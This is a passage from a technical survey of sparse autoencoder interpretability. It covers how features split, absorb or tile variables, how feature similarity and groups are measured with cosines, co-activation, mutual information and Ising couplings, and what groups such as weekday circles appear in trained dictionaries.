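- No two directions anywhere in the dictionary have a cosine larger in size than $\mu$, where $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$.
- The SAE reconstructs every point of the shape with an error of at most $\varepsilon$.

Those $k$ features alone then reconstruct the shape with an error of at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because it requires $\mu$ to be below 1/3 for a circle and below 1/7 for a shape that needs four dimensions. It applies to the whole dictionary, so one pair of shards, such as the features for "the" and "whose", is enough to violate it. Even 512 random directions in 128 dimensions should include more than a dozen pairs that exceed the 1/3 limit.

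The theorem also assumes an ideal procedure, orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time and recalculates the activations after each choice. This procedure can assign negative activations, so it needs only two features to represent a circle. An ordinary SAE, whose activations can't be negative, needs at least three to represent a full circle around its offset. The theorem therefore describes what is possible with a very good dictionary, and a trained encoder can do worse.

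Bhalla and colleagues used eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in six variants each. They placed the 48 shapes in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space, scaled them to the same average size, and made each input by adding together four shapes chosen at random. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million inputs, varying only the number of active features $k$, from 3 to 25.

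To score how well the features captured each shape, they chose the few decoder directions that best explained the shape's true contribution, roughly as many as the shape has dimensions. They then measured how much of that contribution they could reconstruct using only those features' activations. They also counted the features that fired on at least 10% of the shape's points and measured how widely each feature's responses spread over the shape.

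The capture score peaked near $k = 4$. Below that, unrelated shapes shared features. At high $k$, many redundant features fired on each point, and a small group explained less of the shape. Since only $k$ changed, and not the data or the dictionary size, the additional redundancy came from the SAE. A likely reason is that nothing penalizes activity, so once the necessary features are active, the SAE can fill any of the $k$ places left over with features that overlap with them.

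The location of the peak is less certain than its existence, because the sweep included only one value below 4. Setting $k = 4$ also allows too few active features to capture most shapes completely. The shapes need between one and four dimensions each, about 2.6 on average, so four of them need about ten active features, but $k = 4$ provides an average of only one per shape. The couplings between features, which Bhalla and colleagues used to recover the groups afterwards, were clearest at 8 to 16 active features. The right value of $k$ may therefore depend on whether one wants the most compact group or the most recognisable one.

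The test is also easier than working with a language model in one respect, because the 48 shapes need only about 126 dimensions in total and could fit into the 128 available without superposition. Their random subspaces do overlap somewhat, however.

### One signed feature or two opposed ones

Some variables can vary in either direction from zero, such as pressure that can be too high or too low, and an ordinary SAE needs two opposed features for each. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) allows negative activations, so one feature can cover both directions. The feature's activation is zero when the value is near zero and otherwise has the same sign as the value. Like other gated SAEs, this one computes separately whether a feature fires and how strongly.

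Their first synthetic test used 128 signed variables with random directions in 512 dimensions. Each variable occurred on 5% of inputs and was positive 70% of the time. For each SAE, they calculated how much its reading of a variable would have to be multiplied to match the true values (ideally by 1), separately for positive and negative values.

| SAE | Features | Squared error | Factor, positive values | Factor, negative values |
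|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative | 128 | 0.01298 | 0.588 | −0.051 |
| Nonnegative | 256 | 0.00996 | 1.017 | 1.037 |
| Signed | 128 | 0.00996 | 1.039 | 1.055 |

With 128 features, the nonnegative SAE failed on the negative values, which were rarer. With 256 features, it did as well as the signed SAE did with 128. The pair of opposed features therefore results from the activation function, since a dictionary without such pairs can represent the same data.

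A second test put the variables into a plane, where their directions overlap heavily. Wieciech and colleagues counted a variable as held by a single signed feature if the feature pointed along the variable's direction (an absolute cosine of at least 0.9) and its activation had the correct sign for both positive and negative values. The signed SAE learned such features when one variable was active at a time. In a version with 16 variables, the share that met this criterion fell below 5% when two or more were active together. The best matching feature still had a correlation of about 0.55 with the true signed value, so some information survived. Giving the signed SAE twice as many features made this correlation fall faster, perhaps because one signed feature and two opposed ones then describe a variable equally well.

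Wieciech and colleagues limit their claim about single features to the case of one active variable and do not expect it to hold at realistic levels of superposition. But the two tests together suggest that the number of active variables does not explain the failure by itself. In the first test, one signed feature per variable still worked with six variables active on a typical input, but the 128 directions in 512 dimensions were almost perpendicular. In a plane, any two of the sixteen directions can add up to any point if their strengths are free, so an input with two active variables gives little information about which two they are, and no SAE could do much better on such data.

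Signed features can also cause the opposite error, in which one feature represents two unrelated variables. If two equally common variables never occur together and their directions have a cosine $c$ of zero or less, a single signed feature loses at least a fraction $(1 + c)/2$ of their squared size. This minimum loss is zero for exact opposites and one half for perpendicular directions. An SAE with too few features may use one for both variables despite the loss.

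### From synthetic data to language models

A synthetic test can prove that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a group of features. Whether the same mechanism produced a particular group in a language model depends on how closely the model's activations resemble the test data, and several attempts to apply synthetic results to language models have gone badly. Tied encoders are one example, and another comes from the same experiments with too few features. The mixed features there fired at several distinct strengths, strongly for their main variable and weakly for the one mixed in. Adding a penalty that pushed each feature away from inputs on which it fired only weakly removed the mixtures. The penalty has so far not worked well on language models, probably because activation strengths there do not fall into separate peaks.

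Signed features are a milder case. In SAEs trained on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, between 4% and 77% of the signed features had measurable activity on both sides, depending on the layer component and the dictionary size. But when Wieciech and colleagues had the two sides judged blind, the sides were seldom opposites that could be named. The synthetic data contained only true opposites, so experiments on it could not have shown that signed features would mostly combine things with no obvious relation.

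The experimenter also knows whether a dictionary is too wide or too narrow. For a language model, the answer may differ by topic. Chanin and colleagues think SAEs almost certainly have fewer features than there are variables to represent, because even extremely wide SAEs miss some. But the same dictionary can have more features than it needs for a frequent topic and too few for a rare one. It would then show absorption on the frequent topic and hedging on the rare one. The best number of active features, $k$, is also harder to determine for a language model. In the sweep it depended on there being four shapes in every input, and nobody knows the corresponding number for a token of text.

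All of these tests also assume that a correct list of variables exists. Bhalla and colleagues say they do not claim that networks follow their model of added shapes. In Bushnaq's example of animals and attributes, two lists describe the activations equally well, so a dictionary that matched one list would get a lower score if the test counted only matches with the other.

Suppose an SAE has a "December" feature whose decoder contains some of the direction for "Christmas". A narrow dictionary could have mixed the two because they are correlated. A wide one could have absorbed one into the other, if most texts in the training data that mention December are about Christmas. Or the two directions could be close together in the network, in which case the decoder is accurate. With synthetic data, comparing the decoder with the true directions shows which explanation is correct. This comparison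 isn't possible in a language model because the true directions are unknown, and the decoder looks much the same in all three cases.

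## How feature groups are found and measured

The true directions in a language model are unknown, so analysts have to look for groups by comparing SAE features with one another. Two features may have similar decoder directions, fire on the same inputs, or change the network's output in the same way. Features that are similar in one of these ways are often not similar in the others, so the groups an analyst finds depend on which kind of similarity they measure.

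### Three ways to compare two features

Suvorikova and colleagues give each property a formula. For features $i$ and $j$ with decoder directions of length one, the decoder, activation and causal similarities are

$$s_{\text{dec}} = d_i \cdot d_j, \qquad s_{\text{act}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}}, \qquad s_{\text{caus}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_i \cdot e_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_i\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2}}$$

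Three cosine similarities compare pairs of features. Decoder similarity is the cosine between their decoder vectors. Activation similarity is the cosine between their activations, so it measures how much the features fire together, taking into account how strongly they fire. It can't fall below zero because activations are never negative. Causal similarity is the cosine between their effects on the output. Feature $i$'s effect, $e_i(x) = g(x - f_i(x)\,d_i) - g(x)$, is the change in the output from removing the feature's contribution $f_i(x)\,d_i$, where $g$ is the rest of the network.

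An analyst can calculate the decoder similarity from the SAE's weights alone. The other two measures are averages over a corpus, so their values for the same SAE change with the corpus. For example, the loanword feature that Dorrell studied fired throughout French Wikipedia, so it would look related to French grammar features there and hardly related to them in English text. The causal similarity takes the most computation, because the later layers have to run again for every feature removed.

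Suvorikova and colleagues use two examples to prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity place no limits on each other. In the first, the network writes a value $z$ along a single direction. One feature has activation $z$ when $z$ is at most 2, another has activation $z$ when $z$ is larger, and both write along the network's direction. Their decoder cosine is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. In the second, the network writes $z$ along the sum of two perpendicular directions. Two features both have activation $z$, and each writes along a different one of these directions. Their decoder cosine is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

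Training is unlikely to produce either pair in exactly this form. The proof allows any nonnegative activations, but a single ReLU encoder that takes only $z$ as input could not switch off when $z$ rises above 2. Real shards can still come close to the first example because their encoders also take the context as input. Sparsity penalties favor merging the perpendicular pair.

The table gives the two measures for pairs of features from the same dictionary, using the simplest version of each kind of sharing. For tiling, eight evenly spaced features cover a circle, and the two features nearest each point represent it.

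| Pair of features | Decoder cosine | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | 1 | 1 |
| Shards that never fire together | near 1 | 0 |
| Complete absorption ("starts with S" and "short") | 0.71 | 0 |
| Neighbouring tiles on the circle | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Opposite tiles on the circle | −1 | 0 |
| Perpendicular features that always fire together | 0 | 1 |

No cutoff on either measure finds all of these pairs. The tiles are the hardest to find because members of one group can range from closely similar to exactly opposite, so a search has to link them through their neighbours. Absorption and sharding give similar results on both measures, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as whether one feature covers a special case of what the other covers.

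Dictionary width also affects activation similarity. Suppose a broad feature in a small dictionary splits into $n$ features in a larger one, which share its decoder direction and take equal parts of its activity in separate contexts. A formula from Suvorikova and colleagues gives an activation similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ between the broad feature and each narrow one. This is 0.71 for two parts, 0.5 for four and 0.25 for sixteen, so a fixed cutoff could match the broad feature with its parts at one width and miss them all at another.

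### What the later layers do with two features

The causal similarity has a simple form if the later layers respond linearly. Their effect is then a fixed matrix $G$, the Jacobian, which turns a small change in the activation vector into a change in the output. Suvorikova and colleagues show that

$$s_{\text{caus}} = s_{\text{act}} \cdot \frac{G d_i \cdot G d_j}{\lVert G d_i\rVert\,\lVert G d_j\rVert}$$

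The second factor is the cosine between the two directions after the later layers have transformed them, which can be far from the decoder cosine. For example, if $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the decoder directions $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$ have a cosine of 0.98. If the later layers remove $u$, only the $v$ components reach the output, and the transformed cosine is −1. Perpendicular directions can have a transformed cosine of 1 if the later layers keep only the component along their sum.

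The other factor is co-activation, so features that never fire together have a causal similarity of zero. This holds even without linearity, because removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Two shards could have identical effects on the output, each in its own contexts, and still score zero. To test whether two shards have the same effect, an analyst should compare their effects on the inputs where each one fires, without multiplying by co-activation.

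In a real network the Jacobian varies with the input. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the linearised similarity still can't exceed a form of co-activation that gives more weight to inputs where the later layers respond strongly to both features. The linear approximation can also give the wrong effect for removing a feature. If the output is $z + Kz^3$ and the activation vector is at $z = 0$, removing a contribution of 1 changes the output by $-(1+K)$, but the Jacobian estimate is −1 for any $K$.

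### Two colour shards and a fabric feature

In an invented example, an analyst runs an SAE on 100,000 tokens. A feature for the colour of clothes fires on 5,000 of them, a feature for the colour of food also fires on 5,000, and a feature for fabric fires on 6,000. Each feature has an activation of 1 whenever it fires.

| Pair | Decoder cosine | Tokens on which both fire | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
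| Clothes colour and food colour | 0.95 | 20 | 0.004 |
| Clothes colour and fabric | 0.10 | 4,500 | 0.82 |
| Food colour and fabric | 0.10 | 300 | 0.05 |

With a cutoff of 0.7 on the decoder cosine, the features for clothes colour and food colour form a group that excludes fabric. With the same cutoff on activation similarity, clothes colour is grouped with fabric, and food colour is ungrouped. The features in the first group share a variable, colour, while those in the second share a topic, clothing, in which two variables tend to occur together. The two measures also differ in this way for a real pair of features, Zhang and Wang's features for "the" and for possessives such as "whose".

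Decoder cosine is therefore the natural measure for finding shards, but it misses features that jointly represent a variable along perpendicular directions. It also groups features for different variables if the network represents those variables along overlapping directions, as the word model of Prieto and colleagues did for "December" and "Christmas".

### A correlation threshold and connected components

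The simplest way to get from pairs to groups is to link similar features and follow the links. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, did this for a model that plans a car's path from a camera image, its recent motion and an intended route (straight, left or right). Their SAE has 384 features, of which at most 24 fire on any scene. They used 106,360 scenes and four steps:

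1. Record whether each feature is on or off in every scene, and drop features that are on in fewer than 0.5% or more than 50% of scenes. This leaves 258 features. All but one of the dropped features were too rare.
2. Calculate the correlation between the on/off records of every remaining pair (for binary data, statisticians call this the phi coefficient).
3. Link two features if their correlation reaches a threshold $\tau$.
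4. Treat every connected set of at least three features as a group, whether the links between its members are direct or run through other features.

| Threshold | Features in a group | Groups | Group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 238 | 1 | 238 |
| 0.35 | 161 | 4 | 64, 36, 34, 27 |
| 0.40 | 128 | 6 | 43, 29, 27, 23, 3, 3 |

At a correlation threshold of 0.20, chains of weak links join 238 features into a single group that mixes different kinds of driving. Gagvani and colleagues chose 0.35 for their main analysis because it separates these kinds and keeps more features in each group than 0.40 does. At 0.40, the four groups remain, with 67% to 85% of their members. Greedy modularity maximisation, which uses no correlation threshold, gave 94.3% of the features the same label. The main division is thus fairly stable when the threshold is high enough to keep the groups from merging, although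 the number and sizes of the groups are not.

To check what the groups represent, Gagvani and colleagues assigned each scene to the group with the highest average activation and labelled each group with the most common route among its scenes. The labels matched the intended route in 98.3% of scenes. The network receives the route as an input, so it has access to this information. But two of the four groups fire on straight driving, one at low speed and one at high speed. Each group therefore seems to represent a kind of scene that combines several variables, rather than one variable divided among the group's features.

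Because groups are built by following links, two members of a group may also be only loosely related. The largest group has 64 features, but at most 24 can fire on a scene, so the whole group is never active at once.

The correlation misses sharing between a broad feature and a narrow one that fires only where the broad one does, and between features that fire together less often than chance. If a broad feature fires on 40% of scenes and a narrow one fires on 5%, always alongside the broad one, their correlation is only 0.28, so a threshold of 0.35 leaves them unlinked. The two colour shards have a correlation of −0.05, so no positive threshold can link them. A negative threshold would hardly help with sparse features, because two features that each fire on 1% of inputs and never together have a correlation of −0.01, which is barely distinguishable from no relation.

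### Mutual information and communities

For larger dictionaries, researchers often replace connected components with community detection, which looks for sets of features with many links inside and few outside. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Anatomy of Post-Training* to study what preference data teach a language model. They grouped features because a large SAE can split one behaviour into many narrow features. Their SAE was trained on a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and has about 65,000 features.

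They also reduced each feature to on or off, and then calculated the mutual information of every pair, which measures how much knowing one feature's state reduces uncertainty about the other's:

$$\mathrm{MI}(i,j) = H_i + H_j - H_{ij}$$

Here $H_i$ is the entropy of feature $i$'s on/off state, a measure of how uncertain that state is, and $H_{ij}$ is the entropy of the two features' states taken together. Dividing by $\sqrt{H_i H_j}$ keeps frequent features from dominating. They kept the top 1% of pairs as links, weighted each link by its normalised mutual information, and ran the Leiden algorithm. Leiden and the older Louvain algorithm usually look for the division with the highest modularity:

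$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\Big(A_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\Big)\,\delta_{ij}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between features $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total weight of feature $i$'s links, $m$ is the total weight of all links, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the two features are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the weight expected if the same links were placed at random. A higher resolution $\gamma$ tends to produce smaller groups.

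*Anatomy of Post-Training* dropped communities with fewer than four features, which left 814 groups. If every feature belonged to one of them, they would average about 80 features each. The earlier measurements behind *Many Are My Names* found only about 1.5 to 3 features per split variable. One of the 814 groups covers texts about Judaism and Christianity, including scripture, doctrine and worship. Such groups are closer to topics than to variables. That suits a study of whole behaviours, but a group's size doesn't measure how many features share a variable. If 1.5 to 3 features per variable is typical, the four-feature minimum may also discard many groups that do consist of one split variable.

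The large groups are partly a result of the method. Keeping 1% of the pairs among 65,000 features gives each feature about 650 links on average. Doubling the dictionary's width would double that number, even if the network's variables stayed the same. Maximizing modularity also tends to merge small groups in a large graph. Merging two groups raises $Q$ when the total weight of the links between them exceeds $\gamma K_1 K_2/2m$, where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the groups' total link weights. With about 21 million equal links and $\gamma = 1$, a single link between two groups of five fully connected features is enough to merge them.

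*ISBC* (2026), which learns short binary codes for text instead of SAE features, found that its community boundaries depended on the resolution. It ran Leiden only on positive associations, so a negative association between units could not put them in the same group.

Mutual information captures negative as well as positive association, so in principle it can detect shards, where one feature being on means the other is off. But when features are sparse, this relationship carries very little information. In the colour example, the normalised mutual information is 0.63 for clothes colour and fabric but only 0.01 for the two colour shards. The link between the shards may therefore miss the top 1%, and if it is included, it has very little weight.

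The grouping also depends on the unit of text. Features for drinking, brewing and trading coffee might never fire on the same token but often fire in the same article. An analyst would then group them if they recorded which features fired in each passage, but not if they recorded each token separately. Using longer passages also groups features for different variables that belong to the same topic.

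Features grouped by their firing patterns sometimes also have similar decoder directions. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) applied the Louvain and Leiden community-detection algorithms to links between features in successive layers of a network. In the communities it illustrates, features from the same layer had decoder cosine similarities of at least 0.75, although the algorithms had not used these values. The illustrated communities were chosen examples, so they don't show how often the two measures agree.

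### Couplings between features that avoid each other

In their study of manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues wanted a method that also finds tiles, which seldom fire together. They adapted the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms push one another to point the same way or opposite ways. Each feature has a state $s_i$ of 1 when it fires and −1 when it doesn't, and the probability of a whole pattern of states is

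$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires overall. Given the states of all the other features, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

Calculating this probability exactly would require a sum over every possible pattern. Bhalla and colleagues instead predict each feature from the rest, using the fact that the log odds of feature $i$ firing are

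$$2\Big(h_i + \sum_{j \ne i} J_{ij}\,s_j\Big)$$

They choose the couplings that make these predictions most accurate, with a penalty on complexity to avoid fitting noise. Then they run Louvain on the absolute values $|J_{ij}|$, so that features can be grouped for either strong attraction or strong exclusion. Finally, they check whether each group's activations vary mainly in a few dimensions, as expected if the group represents a low-dimensional shape.

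Conditioning on the other features removes indirect links. Suppose three features each fire on half of the inputs. The first and third are both coupled to the second with $J = 0.69$, but their coupling to each other is zero. Their correlation is still 0.36, which would be enough to link them at the threshold of 0.35 in the driving study.

A coupling also registers exclusion between sparse features much more clearly than a correlation does. For two features considered alone, it equals a quarter of the logarithm of the odds ratio:

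$$J_{12} = \frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{p(\text{both})\;p(\text{neither})}{p(\text{only 1})\;p(\text{only 2})}$$

The colour shards have a coupling of −0.66 despite a correlation of only −0.05. Clothes colour and fabric have a coupling of 1.58, and food colour and fabric have none. The method would therefore link the two shards, which the correlation threshold couldn't do. But it would also link clothes colour to fabric, even more strongly, unless other features in the dictionary explained why the two occur together.

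The signs of the couplings within a group can indicate how its features represent a shape. The couplings should be mostly positive if the same few features together represent every point, mostly negative if each feature covers its own region (tiling), and mixed in the diluted state. After finding a group, an analyst can use these signs to tell joint representation from tiling, which neither the decoder cosine nor a positive correlation threshold allows.

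Exclusion has other causes, though. Features for French and German text will seldom fire on the same token, whether one treats them as two values of the variable "language" or as two separate variables. Detecting exclusion between sparse features also takes a lot of data. If two unrelated features each fire on one token in a thousand, they fire together by chance about once in a million tokens. Never seeing them together in a million tokens is then little evidence of exclusion, and an analyst would need several million to detect it.

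### How well the couplings recover known groups

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the method on their synthetic shapes. If the method works, the matrix of couplings should show strong blocks along its diagonal when the features are sorted by shape. The blocks were clear with 8 to 16 active features and weak with fewer. With more than 16, the extra features split a shape's block into fragments, so the method would count one variable as several groups. When the blocks were clear, decoding each recovered group by itself reproduced the forms of all eight kinds of shape.

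Researchers compared five measures of how closely features are related in Llama-3.1-8B: decoder cosine, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, correlation of activation strengths, pointwise mutual information (which compares how often two features fire together with how often they would by chance), and Ising couplings. They took the top three features for each of three variables with labelled data (colours, days of the week and temperature) and checked whether each measure was high within a set and low between sets. The couplings and the conditional probability separated the sets most cleanly, while decoder cosine and correlation failed to separate them.

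This test covered only nine features, and the Ising model showed no clear advantage over the conditional probability, which is much easier to calculate. The good result for conditional probability suggests that the features within each set often fired together, so the test may not have included the exclusive tiles for which negative couplings matter most. The failure of the decoder cosine shows that features of one variable need not point in similar directions, as the geometry of a circle predicts. The measure may still be useful, since Engels and colleagues had used it to cluster features when they looked for multi-dimensional variables such as the days of the week.

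Bhalla and colleagues then searched a dictionary of 32,768 features without labels. The search found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which they already knew were present. It also found a group they had not looked for, which represents the degree of uncertainty or measurement error in scientific text. They still describe this kind of search as unreliable, because a feature that responds to parts of several variables blurs the boundaries between groups. They regard the search as a workaround until SAEs can learn such shapes directly.

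### Counting features by entropy

A different approach skips the groups and asks how many features a representation effectively uses. Bereska and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, take each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation over a corpus and calculate

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Bereska and colleagues count the effective number of features by taking the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the features' shares of total activation. If 100 features are equally active, the count is 100. Features that hardly ever fire add almost nothing to it. They interpret the count as the number of neurons a network would need to represent the same features without interference. Dividing it by the actual number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

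Bereska and colleagues counted effective features in networks given adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered slightly to cause errors. They found that this training could increase the count while improving robustness. The count rose on simple tasks when the network had capacity to spare, and fell on complex tasks or in small networks. The increases conflict with one hypothesis, which holds that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs because small disturbances can exploit the interference it causes. If so, more robust networks should have fewer effective features.

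The count can rise without the network representing more variables. If $n$ equally used features divide a variable whose share was $p$, the entropy rises by $p \ln n$ and the count is multiplied by $n^p$. With 100 equally active variables, dividing one of them among four features raises the count from 100 to 101.4, and dividing all of them the same way raises it to 400. The four coffee features have an effective count of 4.0, although they represent only one variable. Four exact duplicates would also have a count of 4, so the count can't be used to distinguish division from redundancy.

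Absorption can raise the count without adding a feature. With the frequencies from the toy test by Chanin and colleagues, the count is 1.57 for the faithful pair of features and 1.78 for the absorbing pair. Wider dictionaries tend to have higher counts because they split more variables. Comparing two networks therefore requires SAEs of the same width and sparsity, and even then one network's activations may cause more splitting than the other's.

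If the analyst knows the groups, the count separates into two factors:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N_{\text{groups}} \times \exp\Big(\sum_g q_g H_g\Big)$$

Here $N_{\text{groups}}$ is the same entropy count applied to whole groups, $q_g$ is a group's share of the total activation, and $H_g$ is the entropy of the shares within that group. For the coffee features alone, the first factor is 1 and the second is 4.0. After adversarial training, a rise in the first factor would suggest that the network represents more variables, and a rise in the second would suggest that more features share each variable. The split between the two factors depends on how the analyst drew the groups. In the driving SAE, a correlation threshold of 0.20 would put almost all of the entropy into the second factor, and a threshold of 0.40 would move much of it into the first.

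## Groups observed inside trained dictionaries

Since 2024, researchers have found groups of related features in many trained SAEs. Those who searched by co-activation mostly found topics and their subtopics, while those who searched by decoder direction found circles of weekdays and months. Further evidence is needed to tell whether such a group comes from the network or from the SAE.

### Feature families in scientific abstracts

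O'Neill, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings of abstracts from 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 computer science papers, with a single vector representing each abstract. The dictionaries had 3,072 to 9,216 features. They looked for feature families, each with a frequent "parent" feature for a broad topic and several rarer "child" features for parts of it.

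To find families, they calculated what fraction of the times one feature fired another fired too, and linked the two if this fraction exceeded 10%. Unlike a correlation, this fraction is high whenever a rare feature fires only alongside a common one. They then reduced the links to a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest links that don't form a loop. They pointed each remaining link from the more frequent feature to the rarer one, so a family is a feature at the top of the tree and everything below it. When they removed the parent features and repeated the search, they found smaller families inside the larger ones.

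The median family had five to seven features. Children fired with their parent 7 to 12 times as often as with one another in the astronomy dictionaries, and 1.2 to 3.5 times as often in the computer science dictionaries. O'Neill and colleagues take this as evidence of a hierarchy, but the ratio is not adjusted for how often each feature fires. If all the features fired independently and the parent fired ten times as often as each child, the ratio would be 10. The tree assigns parents and children by frequency, so it produces a hierarchy whether or not the topics have one.

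The families show that many general features still fire alongside specific ones. Dorrell's theorem rules this out only for L1 dictionaries, so it does not apply to these TopK SAEs. A TopK SAE could still free a slot by folding the parent feature into each child, but this makes the reconstruction less accurate when the ratio of parent to child varies, as it probably does across abstracts. If a parent never fired with a child that had absorbed it, the search could not have linked them.

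### Features that fire together and lie close together

Neither decoder similarity nor co-activation mathematically constrains the other, but the two could still be related in a trained SAE. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Geometry of Concepts*, using an SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They counted how many 256-token blocks each pair of features both fired in, and grouped the features by these counts without using their directions. With two groups, one fired on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split mainly into features that fired on dialogue and short messages and features that fired on long scientific papers.

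Li and colleagues then checked whether the groups occupied different regions of the space of decoder directions. First, they regrouped the features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got with shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-activation group from its decoder direction, and it scored 74 standard deviations above what they got with random directions.

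These figures rule out chance, but they do not measure how strong the relationship is, because with 16,000 features even a weak relationship would be many standard deviations from zero. Each group also contains thousands of features, so two features for different variables can belong to the same group simply because both are common in computer code.

Li and colleagues also looked for a finer pattern, in which the step from "man" to "king" is the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". Absorption could produce a similar pattern, because the features for "king" and "queen" would then both contain the direction for royalty. They searched the decoder directions and found mostly noise. The pattern became much clearer in the model's own early activations once they removed unrelated directions such as word length, but that result doesn't show whether SAE features share parts in this way.

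### Circles of weekdays, months and years

Engels and colleagues searched for variables that need more than one dimension to represent. They clustered the dictionary's features by the similarity of their decoder directions, then reconstructed the activations using only one cluster's features at a time. They plotted each reconstruction along its main directions of variation.

They expected this to work because a sparsity penalty favours many features spread around a circle over two features that span its plane, and neighbouring features around the circle have similar directions.

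Layer 7 of GPT-2 small had one cluster for the days of the week, one for the months and one for the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third directions of variation. The main direction corresponded to intensity, and the radius changed with it, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

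The cone may explain why clustering by decoder cosine succeeded. Features on a cone share a component along its axis, which makes their cosines higher than they would be on a flat circle. If that component accounts for half of each decoder's squared length, the cosine rises from −1 to 0 for features on opposite sides and from 0.62 to 0.81 for neighbouring weekdays.

Engels and colleagues calculated two scores to test whether a cluster represents one irreducible variable. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates of a plane over all rotations. It is zero if some rotation makes the coordinates independent, and it was 0.95 bits for the weekdays. The mixture index is the largest fraction of inputs that fit into a narrow straight band. It is high if the cluster combines variables that never occur together, and it was 0.475 for the weekdays. The three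 circles were among the most irreducible GPT-2 clusters by these scores, although the researchers had already picked them out by eye.

A clear shape does not prove that the network uses it. Engels and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model's representations of the numbers from 0 to 100 formed a U shape that turned out to have no causal role. They therefore tested the circles by intervening on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models added days or months, and found evidence that both models use circular representations in the calculation. They searched SAEs only for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, so the evidence for Llama is about a circle in the activations, not a group of SAE features.

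### How features divide a continuous variable

Bhalla and colleagues studied how individual features cover such shapes in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of SAE, with eight or sixteen times as many features as dimensions and 64, 128 or 256 active features, and analysed the SAEs that explained over 85% of the variance. To trace a shape, they gave the model sentences that differed only in one quantity, such as an age, a temperature or a year.

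They measured how compactly the SAEs represented each shape by adding features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. If a small group captured the shape, the explained variance would level off once the group had about as many features as the shape has dimensions. On average, it levelled off only after far more features had been added. These SAEs were therefore in the diluted state that Bhalla and colleagues had produced in synthetic data by allowing too many active features.

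Plots of each feature's activation against the year, similar to neuroscientists' plots of a neuron's response to a stimulus, showed that many features responded to a limited range of years. Their activation faded smoothly on either side of that range and overlapped with that of neighbouring features. The SAEs divided some parts of a variable more finely than necessary, while several features responded redundantly to other parts. The number of features covering a range is therefore a poor guide to how finely the network distinguishes values within it, and the effect of losing one feature depends on where it lies.

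Most of the SAEs also had features for the last digit of the year, alongside features for the decade. A last-digit feature fired every ten years rather than over one stretch, so these features do not tile the years in the simple sense. The code resembles the one Elhage and colleagues described for coloured shapes, with separate units for shape and colour. Ten digit features and ten decade features can distinguish a hundred years, but only if an analyst reads one of each. If the tokeniser gives the last digit its own token, some of the last-digit features may simply detect that token.

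For the days of the week, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space around the circle and recorded which feature fired most strongly at each point. Features were selective for different days, but the shape of the region where each one fired most strongly varied between SAEs. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle and L1 SAEs along straight boundaries. All the SAEs took activations from the same layer of the same network, so these differences come from the SAEs. How much they matter in practice is unclear, because many of the sampled points lie where real text seldom produces activations.

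Bhalla and colleagues took three features for days or for colours and projected the network's activations onto the space spanned by the features' decoder directions. This projection showed the continuous shape more faithfully than plots of the three features' activations did. Moving the network's activations gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next also changed its predictions smoothly, which is causal evidence for the shape. In these cases the network seems to represent the variable as a whole, and the encoders break it into pieces.

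### Aligned decoders in more than 600 dictionaries

Studies of weekdays and years cannot show how common groups are in general. Zhang and Wang examined more than 600 SAEs of seven types, most of them public and 162 newly trained, for language models with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They counted two features as redundant if their decoder cosine was at least 0.7. Chance cannot explain such pairs, because random directions in 768 dimensions have cosines with a magnitude of about 0.04. But features with similar directions may not carry overlapping information, so "aligned" is more accurate than "redundant".

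Zhang and Wang ranked the features of each SAE by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation on an input, and divided the ranking into quartiles. Features in the top quartile had 1.64 times as many aligned partners as the average active feature (median over SAEs, with a 95% interval of 1.51 to 1.74). That is at least twice as many as the features outside the top quartile had. The ratio to the average active feature was above 1 in 71.5% of the SAEs. They also tried cosine thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9.

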